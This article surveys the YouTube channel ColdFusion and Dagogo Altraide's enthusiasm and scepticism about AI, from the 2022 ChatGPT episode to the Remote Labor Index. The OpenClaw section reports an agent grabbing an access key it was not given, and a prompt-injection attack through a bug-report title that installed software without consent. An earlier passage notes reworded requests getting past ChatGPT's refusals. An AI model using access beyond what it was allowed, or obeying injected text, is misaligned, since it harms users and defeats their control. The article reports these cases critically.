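# ColdFusion on AI: Dagogo Altraide's enthusiasm, his scepticism, and how they have been received

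## The channel, its maker and its audience

ColdFusion is a YouTube channel of documentaries about technology, business, science and history. Dagogo Altraide, an Australian of Nigerian heritage, runs it from Perth in Western Australia and narrates the episodes. The channel had about 5.3 million subscribers in October 2026. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of its main subjects, and its episodes on AI cover topics from early demonstrations by Google to the finances of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altraide trained as a mechanical engineer and does not do AI research himself, but explains other people's work to a general audience.

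### From phone reviews to documentaries

Altraide opened the account on 3 December 2007, according to *ColdFusion YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), from the analytics company vidIQ. He was 17 and used it for mobile phone reviews and guides to apps, according to YesPress' *Dagogo Altraide*, a promotional profile that is useful for his early years but less reliable on later ones. In the standard text accompanying his episodes, which he also publishes as an audio feed, *ColdFusion*, however, Altraide describes an online media company "independently run by Dagogo Altraide since 2009". Older episodes carry a note that the channel was once called ColdfusTion.

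He studied while the channel grew. YesPress dates his mechanical engineering degree from the University of Western Australia to 2012 and his marketing qualification from Curtin University to 2014. *Dagogo Altraide*, an author biography from the period of the book, lists the same two courses without the years. He worked only briefly as an engineer. According to YesPress, he moved from reviews to longer documentaries about companies, inventors and disasters around 2014. He stays off camera, so regular viewers know him mainly by his voice.

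*ColdFusion* covered AI well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An episode from about the end of 2016 linked to an earlier video in which Altraide explained the subject, and in 2018 he covered Duplex, a Google system that could telephone a business and book an appointment in a natural-sounding voice. He returned to AI several times in 2022, with episodes on an enzyme that researchers had designed with AI's help to break down plastic, and on a Google robot that took its instructions through a language model. In June of that year, two Google employees thought that one of the company's chatbots might be sentient. Altraide answered the question of whether an AI can think and feel with a flat no. In the same few lines, he wrote that the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, "looks like it's been conquered".

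Altraide's book *New Thinking* (2019) came out of the same interests. In October 2017 he told an interviewer that he was writing about key moments in technology from the industrial revolution to the 2020s. The book's subtitle runs from Einstein to artificial intelligence, and its 280 pages tell the history of technology through the people who made it. YesPress dates the book to 2018, but Turner Publishing's *ColdFusion Presents* (2019), the catalogue entry for the hardcover, gives 15 January 2019. Altraide advertises the book as the ninth best technology history of all time in the ranking of Book Authority, a recommendation site, but this marketing claim is little evidence of the book's accuracy.

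He also hosted a weekly podcast about technology news, ColdFusion Collective's *Through The Web*, with Tawsif Akkas. Akkas had earlier interviewed him for his own podcast in *Getting 3 Millions Subscribers on YouTube focusing on Quality*, after the channel had passed three million subscribers. *Through The Web* began before 2024, the starting year YesPress gives, since the hosts devoted an episode at the end of 2023 to marking their predictions from a year before. They judged some right, a few half right and "a few totally wrong". Early in 2024 they announced that they were back "but only for a bit", and the last of the 83 episodes in the listing for ColdFusion Collective's *Through The Web* (2024) dates from 16 July that year.

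The podcast was looser than the documentaries and followed AI closely. The hosts reacted to Google's Gemini model and to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, talked about "AI fatigue", and asked the musician and YouTuber Rick Beato about AI in music in an episode titled "Why AI Can Never Replace Musicians". Other guests included Coffeezilla, who investigates online fraud, and Louis Rossmann, who campaigns for the right to repair devices. In mid-2023 Altraide opened one episode by describing meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He has therefore had at least some personal contact with the industry he covers, though this meeting alone would not give him inside knowledge of it.

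### How an episode comes together

The fullest account of Altraide's working method is an interview in Tubefilter's *YouTube Millionaires* (2017), when he was approaching ten years on YouTube. He said that a video based on the news took about three days of research, and that bigger projects took up to two weeks. His examples of bigger projects were the rise and fall of a company and the series *How Big Is…*, which measures the size and reach of large corporations.

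Altraide was asked how he made complex technology sound simple, and spoke of "the distilling of information". He works through the material, asks himself what the people behind it are actually saying, and then either translates the jargon or finds an analogy. The method suits a subject like AI, where a company's announcement often needs translating before anyone can judge it. But it relies on material that other people have produced, and three days leave little time to check that material against anything else.

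Tubefilter reported that Altraide wanted no scene to last longer than five seconds, and wanted viewers to be able to follow roughly what the video was about with the sound off. He used fades to lead people from one idea to the next without overwhelming them. Most of the music comes from other artists, though he often includes a track or two of his own, released under the name Burn Water. He also told the interviewer that he took viewers' constructive criticism into account, on both technical points and phrasing. In the description of a video about people giving up smartphones, for example, he noted in a correction that the minimalist phone he had discussed did have GPS and music.

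Altraide's published source lists show that his mix of primary sources, such as studies, and secondary sources, such as news articles, varies with the topic. For the 2022 episode on Google's robot, he linked the researchers' paper and project page alongside two articles about them. An episode from about 2018 on social media and empathy drew on several journal papers. The news episodes rely more on press coverage. In autumn 2025 the list for ColdFusion's *Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI* contained 20 distinct links, 15 to press articles (eight of them in the *Telegraph*) and five to posts on Reddit, TikTok, Instagram and X.

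Many descriptions of the channel present it as the work of one man. CreatorDB's *ColdFusion* (2026), a profile for advertisers, counts Altraide among the "rare solo operators" at this scale, and YesPress says one person in Perth makes everything. The idea probably comes from Altraide's own introduction, which has been on the channel for years: "I create and narrate all the videos on here." In 2022 the episode credits still named only him, as producer, but by June 2024 they included other people. Altraide and Akkas's *The Fastest Growing Robotics Trends of 2024* credits Altraide as producer, both men as writers, and Tanzim Uddin and Altraide as editors.

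A small team also helps explain the schedule. In October 2026 the channel was releasing a little over three videos a month, averaging nearly 20 minutes each, and one person could hardly keep that up while spending two weeks researching the larger subjects. Even in 2017, when the channel was smaller, Altraide said that he burned out about once every two months. Because the credit is shared, some of the wording in recent scripts may be Akkas's, but Altraide speaks it and is responsible for it as producer, so it is reasonable to treat the positions as his.

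### Reach

Altraide had 1.3 million subscribers when he spoke to Tubefilter in October 2017. In July 2025 vidIQ counted 5.06 million subscribers and 529.8 million total views. CreatorDB listed 5.22 million subscribers on 9 July 2026. OutlierKit's *ColdFusion YouTube channel analysis* put the channel at 5.3 million subscribers and 578.5 million views across 588 videos on 16 October 2026. Growth has slowed since 2025.

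OutlierKit also lists the recent episodes that did unusually well, meaning at least one and a half times the channel's recent median. Several are about AI, and the table lists them alongside the leading episodes on other subjects and the channel's most popular video ever.

| Episode | Views by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three Men Lost in Space – The Apollo 13 Disaster | 17.0 million |
| Samsung is in Crisis | 3.5 million |
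| Why is Gen Z so Poor? | 2.9 million |
| The Windows 11 Crisis | 2.5 million |
| OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble | 2.2 million |
| The AI Industry is a Complete Mess | 1.5 million |
| How to lose $35 Billion Dollars Betting on AI | 1.3 million |

Based on the multiples that OutlierKit gives, the median recent episode has roughly 800,000 views, or about one for every six or seven subscribers, and some of those views come from people who do not subscribe. Profiles of Altraide lead with the subscriber total, but it has built up over almost 19 years, so views per episode are a better guide to how many people now hear what he thinks of AI. Those figures are still large, with 2.2 million views for a 22-minute film about one company's business problems.

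If the table shows any pattern, it is that episodes about something familiar going wrong do well on this channel, whether or not they involve AI. Episodes about Samsung, Windows and the finances of the young did better than the AI episodes with the same sort of title. The three AI episodes in the table are all sceptical, and the much more admiring robotics episode of 2024 had only 463,895 views when an analytics site recorded it. This doesn't prove that gloom about AI attracts viewers, because a list of hits leaves out the sceptical episodes that flopped, and the count for the robotics episode is undated.

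Influence is even harder to measure. One person can account for several views, and the count doesn't show whether viewers watched to the end, believed what they heard or already agreed with it. The make-up of the audience is also uncertain. OutlierKit estimates that 70 per cent of viewers are under 35, while CreatorDB describes an audience that is older than usual for technology channels, with a significant share aged 35 and above. Both describe it as heavily male and mostly based in English-speaking countries, but OutlierKit, at least, infers this from public data, and the actual breakdown is in Altraide's private YouTube account. The author biography adds that teachers have shown his videos in classrooms and lecture halls around the world. That would be better evidence of influence than a view count, since a teacher has to choose the video and vouch for it, but the biography gives no numbers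 or names of institutions.

The channel is also a business. Sponsors of recent episodes include Brilliant, which sells online courses in mathematics and science, and Boot.dev, which teaches programming. Outside estimates of Altraide's income vary too widely to be of much use. In July 2025 vidIQ put it at $4,900 to $14,700 a month, and in October 2026 OutlierKit, counting sponsorship, put it at $15,000 to $49,000. His income depends partly on clicks, which bears on the choice of titles. Viewers and critics have praised his calm delivery but also complained of sensationalism.

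### His position on AI

Following Altraide's views on AI requires distinguishing capability from hype. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, as distinct from what its maker says about it or what a business earns from it. Hype is a claim for a technology that goes beyond the evidence, usually made by someone who stands to profit. A system can be both remarkable and oversold. Most of the products in his recent episodes use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Much of the hype concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

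Altraide admires what AI can do, distrusts the companies that sell it, and worries about its effects on society: on jobs, on people's ability to think for themselves, and on concentrated power, meaning control of the most capable systems and the income from them by a few companies or people. The title of ColdFusion's *It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)* (2022) shows his admiration, and that of ColdFusion's *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble* (2026) shows his distrust. The social worry runs through ColdFusion's *AI is Now Being Used in War* (2026), which covers military use, mass surveillance and the proper limits of government power. His enthusiasm has continued alongside his scepticism. In February 2026, introducing ColdFusion's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)* (2026), he conceded that AI may prove one of the most transformative technologies of the century, "but just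 not yet". In March he covered OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf), in ColdFusion's *How The Internet's Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue* (2026). He said in the introduction that the affair had proved such agents "can be the future but also a huge disaster".

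## What the channel admires in AI and what it fears for society

### The ChatGPT episode

Altraide's admiration for AI is clearest in *It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)*, which ColdFusion released on 16 December 2022, just over two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The episode also contains early versions of most of his later worries. TwinMind and Summify, two services that automatically summarise recordings, have published outlines of it. The outlines agree closely on its content, but their wording is the software's rather than Altraide's.

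Altraide was impressed by the range of things one program could do. A literacy mentor had connected the model to an email account, where it turned a barely grammatical note about starting work on Monday into a professional message. One user had successfully disputed a parking fine with its help. Others asked for a diet and got a calorie target, a week of meals and a shopping list. Some found it more comforting than chatbots built for mental health support. Altraide thought it was especially good at programming, and that this alone might amount to a revolution. He suggested that such a tool could let one person do the work of ten.

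Most of these are single cases that users chose to share, so they show that the system could do something once, but not how often it would succeed. The closest thing to a test came when an economics professor marked a ChatGPT essay, which landed in the bottom 20 per cent of the class. Altraide also pointed to demand for ChatGPT, which reached a million users in five days, compared with two and a half months for Instagram and 41 months for Netflix, though Netflix charged its customers and ChatGPT was free.

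Altraide credited ChatGPT's improvement over OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, to human feedback. People ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst, and further training rewarded the model for answers like those they preferred. This makes a model more helpful, but an answer that looks good can still be false. Altraide was frank about such errors, including ChatGPT's confident explanation that a kilogram of beef weighs more than a kilogram of compressed air. Its knowledge stopped in 2021, and he advised against relying on it for important facts. Its safeguards were also weak. Users had got it to describe how to make a petrol bomb, and it would sometimes refuse a task and then do it when they reworded the request.

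His other reservation was cost. He put the price of one answer at about five cents, ten to a hundred times that of an ordinary Google search, and multiplied it by Google's daily searches:

8.5 billion searches × $0.05 = $425 million a day

The sum is right, and comes to about $155 billion a year. But each one-cent change in the price of an answer changes the daily bill by $85 million, so the result depends heavily on a rough guess. The estimate also assumes that every search would need an AI answer and that answers would stay as expensive as they were in ChatGPT's first weeks. Altraide acknowledged that AI might help make the models cheaper. Cost did not keep the technology out of search for long. By April 2025 he was criticising the AI summaries that Google had put at the top of its search results.

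He judged ChatGPT to be limited, often wrong and too expensive to run for everyone, but truly disruptive, unlike the scams that had recently passed for innovation. He expected major improvements within two years. He described a move from an information age, in which computers deliver facts, to a "knowledge age", in which they interpret those facts.

Part of this outlook came from Sam Altman, whose company sells the technology. In the video's description, ColdFusion promises "some interesting insights from Open AI's CEO Sam Altman" and links to interviews with him. Altraide passed on Altman's advice that students and founders should join a company like OpenAI, go into AI research or build something in the field. An interview with Altman is a primary source for OpenAI's plans but weak evidence of how AI will affect the rest of the economy, because he benefits when people expect a great deal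 from it.

### Jobs and basic income

Altraide expected AI to assist professionals at first and then to reduce the number that employers need. Translators had already felt the effect two years earlier, and artists were alarmed by image generators because a large supply of pictures lowers the price of each one. He thought white-collar workers would be next. He discussed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, as a possible remedy, and described a five-year trial that OpenAI was helping to fund. Such a trial can show what people do with the money, but not whether AI will destroy enough jobs to make the payments necessary or who would pay for them.

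The step from assistant to replacement is doubtful. When each worker gets more done, an employer can cut staff or take on more work, and the choice depends on how much more customers want to buy. In 2025 Altraide himself gave a hopeful example, VisiCalc, the 1979 spreadsheet program that spared accountants hours of recalculation and made those who understood the basics far more productive. Later that year he covered companies that regretted replacing staff with AI.

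In August 2025, Altraide made an episode about young people looking for a first job. According to Summify's *Why Gen Z Graduates Are in Crisis*, a machine summary of the episode, he said that AI was taking over entry-level tasks, and that tariffs, a hiring freeze and economic uncertainty were also reducing the number of openings. He suggested skilled trades as a safer alternative. His own description of the episode mentions both "the threat of AI taking jobs" and "a sluggish job market".

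Later figures support the broad explanation better than one that blames AI alone. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported unemployment of 5.6 per cent among recent US graduates and 4.2 per cent among all workers. The economist Torsten Slok dated the start of this divergence to around April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The same article quotes the explanation that companies are doing little hiring or firing, and that this is worse for graduates because the industries they favour are sensitive to interest rates, trade disputes and slowing immigration. AI could have widened the gap later, but graduate unemployment was about the same as a year earlier, and a strong, growing effect from AI would probably have raised it.

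### Fakes and labels

The 2022 episode included a counterfeit *New York Times* website, for which an AI had written full articles using tweets as prompts. Altraide then described new rules in China that, in his account, required AI-generated content to be officially approved and labelled, and tied AI accounts to real identities. He found the rules heavy-handed but agreed with the labelling, because people should know when a machine has made what they are looking at.

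His reasons were good as far as they went, because the fake site proved that a convincing forgery had become cheap to make. Requiring labels on AI content is a weaker remedy, since honest publishers will comply with the law but forgers have every reason not to. In 2023 Altraide and Akkas discussed a viral AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon, in Through The Web's *Biggest THREAT to Humanity, Fake AI Pentagon Image, Hype Cycle, Sam Altman*, and then turned directly to the problem with social networks that sell verification. Users can't tell much about who is posting from a badge that anyone can buy.

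The March 2026 episode on OpenClaw, the AI agent, adds two cases. Australia's Commonwealth Bank was investigating as much as $1 billion in home loans that it had approved on the basis of false documents, possibly made with AI. On Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents, people prompted their agents to write posts about a private language and a takeover of human systems. Major news outlets reported with alarm that the agents were discussing these subjects. Labelling the posts "made by AI" would have been accurate but still misleading.

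### Weaker thinking

On 28 April 2025, Altraide released ColdFusion's *AI is Making You Dumber. Here's Why*. In the description, he called AI "the first technology to do the thinking for us" and asked how it "could diminish our mental abilities". The title is much more certain than that question. The video was later titled *Is AI Making Us Dumber?*, which is how Summify lists it.

The most detailed written account is Massa Medi's *Is AI Making Us Dumber?*, a third-party article that appears to follow the script closely. Altraide criticised the overuse of consumer AI products but exempted the use of AI in science and medicine. His central idea was cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. He began with a 2020 study in which heavy users of map apps had poorer spatial memory and had not noticed the decline. He argued that if an app that only gives directions can do this, a system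 that writes and reasons might do more.

His main evidence about AI itself was a survey of more than 600 people, in which heavy users depended more on the tools and did worse at critical evaluation. This is almost certainly *AI Tools in Society* (2025), by Michael Gerlich, who surveyed 666 people and interviewed some of them. Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking, and that offloading accounted for much of the link. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't establish that AI caused the lower scores. People who dislike demanding mental work may turn to AI more often. The survey also relied partly on self-reports. To show that AI makes people worse at thinking, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or assign some to use AI and others to go without it.

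Other research gives the worry some support, although the studies don't all measure the same thing. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) reports that a Microsoft study published that April defined critical thinking by Bloom's taxonomy, a common ranking of mental tasks from recalling facts up to evaluating them. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* (2026) describes a newer study which found that AI use reduced people's persistence. The article also cites research in which chatbots' effect on critical thinking varied with how people used them.

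That last finding fits Altraide's advice better than it fits his title. He recommended using AI as a companion and checking its answers, and compared it to the calculator. He noted that teachers had protested against calculators in elementary schools in 1988, but their aim was for children to learn the basic skills first.

Some of his other material supports different claims. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery she had not committed, after facial recognition software matched her to an old photograph. This is a serious example of officials trusting a machine too much, but not evidence that the software weakened anyone's mind. He also described "model collapse", in which AI models trained repeatedly on AI-written text get worse until their output is nonsense. This threatens the quality of the models and of what people read, but only indirectly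 how well people think.

### Human-made music

Altraide makes music himself, and on 30 April 2024 he covered the song generators Udio and Suno in an episode called *AI Just Ended Music (Now it's Personal)* (TheTVDB, 2024). Both programs can produce a complete song with vocals from a typed request. He argued that unlimited new music would lower the value of all music, much as printing money causes inflation. Summify's *Did AI Just End Human Made Music?* records that he thought composers of stock and royalty-free tracks were most at risk.

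The comparison with money works for those composers. Someone who needs two minutes of cheerful background music can swap one track for another, so a free substitute drives down the price. It works less well for a musician whose listeners want that person's songs. Altraide allowed for something like this when he suggested that live performance might become more valuable as generated music spread. His guest, Rick Beato, expected AI to reduce musicians' incomes but not to replace them, because people enjoy playing instruments. Altraide also thought the generators might be useful as a source of samples, according to another machine summary, Recall's *Did AI Just End Music?* (2024).

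He also raised a copyright objection. Requests modelled closely on an existing song, such as Abba's "Dancing Queen", could produce a very similar melody and rhythm. This suggests that the companies had trained their systems on copyrighted recordings, but doesn't prove it. More than 200 artists had signed an open letter asking developers to stop using AI in ways that infringe on and devalue their work.

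The episode is less convincing when Altraide argues that generated music lacks a human element that listeners respond to. One of his own examples counts against this. In a 1997 experiment, an audience mistook a Bach-style piece by a music theory teacher for the work of a computer. Beato, too, thought an AI song could top the charts if people liked it. Listeners may well care who made a song once they know, which is a reason to label AI music, but it doesn't mean they can hear the difference.

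### Concentrated power

In 2022 Altraide forecast an AI industry with three layers. A small number of companies would train very large base models with general knowledge of language and the world. Start-ups would adapt those models to whole fields such as law or medicine. Individual businesses would then tailor the adapted models, as a law firm might with a legal model. The ColdFusion episode presents this mainly as an opportunity, because a newcomer would not have to build an AI from scratch.

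The same structure gives the companies that own the base models a great deal of power. They can raise their prices, change their terms or launch products that compete with the start-ups relying on them. The forecast also suited OpenAI, which was selling a base model, and it closely resembles Altman's account of the business. In 2025 he was still describing a plan to create powerful base models for others to build on, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a summary of his talk to the firm.

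DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, tested the forecast in January 2025. Its R1 model rivalled the leading American systems, and in reaction the stock market lost about $1 trillion in value and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 18 per cent (Asia Society, 2025). Until then, Scott Nover wrote in *How DeepSeek changed China’s AI ambitions*, Silicon Valley had seemed to have the industry "in a chokehold". Altraide responded on 29 January with ColdFusion's *China’s DeepSeek* (2025), whose description calls DeepSeek "the AI model that's changed the game" and mentions OpenAI's accusation of theft. Two weeks later he profiled the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in ColdFusion's *How A Chinese Villager Shook Silicon Valley [DeepSeek Founder]* (2025).

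The DeepSeek episodes complicate his earlier picture more than they overturn it. They show that a newcomer from outside the United States could join the companies training the best models. By March 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax and Zhipu had also released major models, and open-source development was gaining momentum (Asia Society, 2026). Models that anyone can download weaken a supplier's hold over its customers. But most businesses still build on models that other companies have trained, as Altraide predicted, and several of the new suppliers are giants themselves. If DeepSeek did draw on OpenAI's work, as OpenAI has alleged, its success also depended partly on the leader it was challenging.

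### AGI and loss of control

Altraide has taken no clear public position on whether AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, although he has had obvious occasions to do so. In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and warned about the dangers of the technology. Altraide and Akkas discussed him for just under five minutes on the podcast Through The Web, in *Godfather of AI is SCARED, IBM Replacing Workers, Hollywood Writers Strike, Vice*. In *AGI and the Future, Snap AI Negative Reviews, Meta's Stock U-Turn, Grimes*, they spent ten and a half minutes on the question "How will AGI change us?" and then three minutes on how ColdFusion had affected Altraide's cynicism. The podcast's notes list topics and times but no conclusions. Another episode that spring had a chapter called "Biggest Threat to Humanity", but the threat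 isn't named in its notes.

In the documentary on thinking, Altraide uses Hinton for a different purpose, quoting his remark that ChatGPT is an "idiot savant" that cannot tell truth from lies to make a point about unreliability. The same phrase appears in the OpenClaw episode. Medi's version of the 2025 script mentions AI overlords only in passing, as a hypothetical.

The OpenClaw episode deals with loss of control most directly, and it shows both what Altraide admires in AI and what he fears. According to Summify's outline, he began with what the agent could do. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had sent it a voice message, which he had never set it up to handle. The agent converted the file, found an access key for an OpenAI service on his computer, used the service to transcribe the audio, and replied. It also saved another user $4,200 by haggling over a car.

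The same freedom made OpenClaw dangerous. It often broke down or misread instructions, and people had given it access to their files and email. It was also open to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in ordinary text. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of an incoming email as one stream of words, so it may obey a stranger's instructions. In one case, an attacker put a command in the title of a bug report, and an AI program that sorted such reports carried it out. The attack led to OpenClaw being installed on about 4,000 developers' machines without their owners' consent.

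"Rogue" in the title therefore means unreliable and easy to hijack. Altraide's examples are a reason not to give an agent like this unrestricted access to a computer, and Steinberger himself had warned non-technical users not to use his unfinished project. The examples don't settle the question that worries Hinton. Better engineering could fix many of OpenClaw's faults, but a more reliable agent could do more damage if it pursued the wrong goal.

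## Doubts about AI companies and their claims

Altraide's episodes on the AI business question whether products are what their sellers say they are, whether AI can do the work, and whether it makes money. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, because a company can lie about software that works, or lose money on it. The episodes often don't separate these questions, so a fraud, a failed test and a large loss all seem to support the same verdict on AI.

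### From defence to doubt

Altraide was still defending AI in September 2024. Recall's *Are We All Wrong About AI?* (2024), a machine summary of that month's episode, lists uses in chip-making, conservation, prosthetic limbs, medicine and battery research. Nvidia's software had cut the time to make photomasks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon, from weeks to hours. Google and several Australian groups were searching satellite images for surviving kelp off Tasmania, which has lost 95 per cent of its original kelp. Altraide ended by hoping that viewers would think less badly of AI. This is broadly consistent with his later scepticism, because most of those systems do a narrow job for specialists who can check the result, while his doubts mainly concern general-purpose products that companies sell to offices and the public.

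That December he covered OpenAI's troubles. The episode description in TheTVDB's *Inside OpenAI's Turbulent Year* (2024) mentions a whistleblower's death and the departure of senior staff, but also "a promising breakthrough". In July 2025 he covered the collapse of the start-up Builder.ai, and in the autumn he covered companies that regretted replacing staff. His subject on 7 November was "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and a model writes it. According to TheTVDB's *Are We Really Ready for AI Coding?* (2025), some people believed it was the future and others had "serious doubts", and the description leaves the question open. Altraide released two similar films that month, "Why Apple Just Gave Up on AI" and "The AI Device Nobody Asked For".

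### Sellers and their promises

Builder.ai promised to use AI to build apps for its customers. Altraide (2025), in *Builder.ai*, blamed the company's collapse on "lies and deceptive marketing" that had fooled some of the largest investors. Company records can settle such doubts because they show what the firm told its customers and investors, who did the work, and how much money came in.

But a fraud is weak evidence about AI in general. If a company's staff secretly do work it credits to software, its software probably wasn't good enough, but a competitor's might be. One spectacular case also doesn't show how common such deception is. Such a case is still a good reason for buyers to ask for a demonstration and for investors to look at the accounts.

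Hype is more common than fraud and harder to judge, because it usually concerns the future. Sam Altman promised a "Cambrian explosion of creativity" from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, according to digifella's *OpenAI Sora’s Demise* (2026), a summary of Altraide's April 2026 episode. OpenAI later shut the app down. Altman may have believed what he said, so his failed forecast was not necessarily a lie. The February episode on OpenAI includes a more serious charge, that Altman misled board members before they removed him in 2023. That charge is relevant to whether he can be trusted, but it isn't evidence about whether ChatGPT works.

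The episode on replaced staff mixes these doubts more thoroughly. It has appeared under two titles, one about companies' regret and another, listed on TheTVDB, *Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong* (2025). ColdFusion linked to several reports, including one about a bank that replaced workers with a chatbot and then rehired them, and another about Taco Bell rethinking voice AI at its drive-throughs. The bank's chatbot did the job badly, so that case is about capability. Other companies might regret the change because they saved little or because a salesman promised too much.

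These cases show that some employers replaced staff with AI too early, but not how many, because a bank that rehires its staff makes the news, while one that replaces them without trouble often does not. In the episode's description, which is more balanced than either title, ColdFusion concedes that AI has disrupted certain roles.

### The Remote Labor Index

Altraide argues most directly against AI's capability in *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)*, released on 13 February 2026. It relies on the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explained how they built the test. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, or Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

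The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They excluded physical work, such as local photography; work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking; and work that is hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also excluded projects that required talking to a client or working in a team. This left 43 categories, and the finished test covers 23 of them.

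The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 each. They added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere, including some they commissioned. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The average project cost about $630, the figure Altraide used, but a few expensive ones raise the average. The median cost was $200, and the median time was 11.5 hours.

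An agent received the brief and the files and had to produce the finished work. Three evaluators then compared its version with the professional's, asking whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decided. The score gives no credit for partial success:

automation rate = projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's ÷ all projects

The best of the six agents, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects in 240. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 0.8 per cent. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the AI work, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupted files in 17.6 per cent. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

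The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5 per cent of the work would still agree about 95 per cent of the time. A better reason to trust the low scores is that so many of the failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked the work that evaluators had passed, to catch mistakes in the AI's favour. The software around a model also affected its score somewhat. GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 per cent when it operated a computer through the screen.

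By the time Altraide made his episode, the project's website had newer scores, and he used them. According to a machine summary of the episode, he gave 3.75 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 5 per cent for its successor, Opus 4.6. The first figure accounts for the 96 per cent in the title. He also told viewers that the paper had tested older models, and he described the kinds of work that AI did well.

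The ColdFusion episode's description of the study as one that "pits humans directly against AI for paid work" is loose, because most of the professionals had finished their projects before the researchers became involved, and no client was waiting for the AI's version.

### Why projects are not jobs

Failing at 96 per cent of these projects does not mean failing at 96 per cent of jobs, because each project in the index is a single commission, while a job is a continuing role made up of many tasks. The sample also comes from remote freelance work, so it excludes nurses and bricklayers, and its mix of projects does not reflect how many people do each kind of work across the economy.

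The exclusions could have raised or lowered the overall score. Leaving out dealings with clients and colleagues probably raised it, since these are often the hard part of a job, while leaving out back-end programming probably lowered it, because models were already comparatively good at code.

The all-or-nothing scoring matters even more. An agent that got most of an architect's drawings right but made a mistake in the last few would score zero, yet the architect might correct the mistake and finish in two days instead of five. An employer could then need fewer architects. Mazeika and colleagues cite other research that found models nearly matched humans on particular writing, web search and administrative tasks. The index measures whether AI can take over a whole project, so AI could score low and still have large effects on employment. By the same reasoning, a score of 40 per cent would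 not mean that 40 per cent of jobs were at risk.

According to the summary of the ColdFusion episode, Altraide concludes that AI is a tool and that nobody should assume it can broadly replace workers today. This is more careful than his title, and the study supported it in February 2026, but some of his other material did not. He cited about 100 AI-related malfunctions logged by the US Food and Drug Administration, including botched surgeries. Without knowing how many operations used such systems, viewers couldn't tell whether AI had made surgery more or less safe. The devices also had little in common with an agent that edits video.

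### Had progress peaked?

The same episode used the views of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun argues that a system trained on text learns to imitate language without understanding the world it describes, and that more data and computing power only improve the imitation. In his view, current designs may be near their peak, and further progress depends on new basic research. He had recently left Meta to start a company based on a different approach, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

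Eight days later, Altraide made a related argument in *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble*. According to a machine summary of the ColdFusion episode, he said that an OpenAI project called Orion had failed to outperform GPT-4, and he drew on the writer Cal Newport's explanation that a bigger model is no longer automatically smarter. This claim is narrower than LeCun's. Developers can improve a model without enlarging it, for example by training it on problems with checkable answers or by giving it better tools and more time. Altraide also mentioned research into newer methods.

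Later scores on the Remote Labor Index were much higher than those in his episode. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | When reported | Score | Equivalent in 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
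| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 episode | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 episode | about 5% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% each | about 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Luck can't explain a rise this large. With 240 projects, a score of 3.75 per cent is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2 to 7 per cent, but not with anything near 41. In the original paper, Mazeika and colleagues had already found that newer models generally beat older ones when evaluators compared the agents' work directly, even though nearly all of it still fell short of the professional standard.

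"Near their peak" was therefore wrong as a forecast of what language models would soon be able to do. LeCun's deeper claim may still be right, because a freelance commission does not test whether a system understands the world as a person does. Altraide deserves credit for the words "but just not yet" in his description, which made the finding provisional. Nine months later the best model still failed at nearly 59 per cent of the projects, so he was right that AI could not yet replace professionals across the board, but by then the figure in his title was badly out of date.

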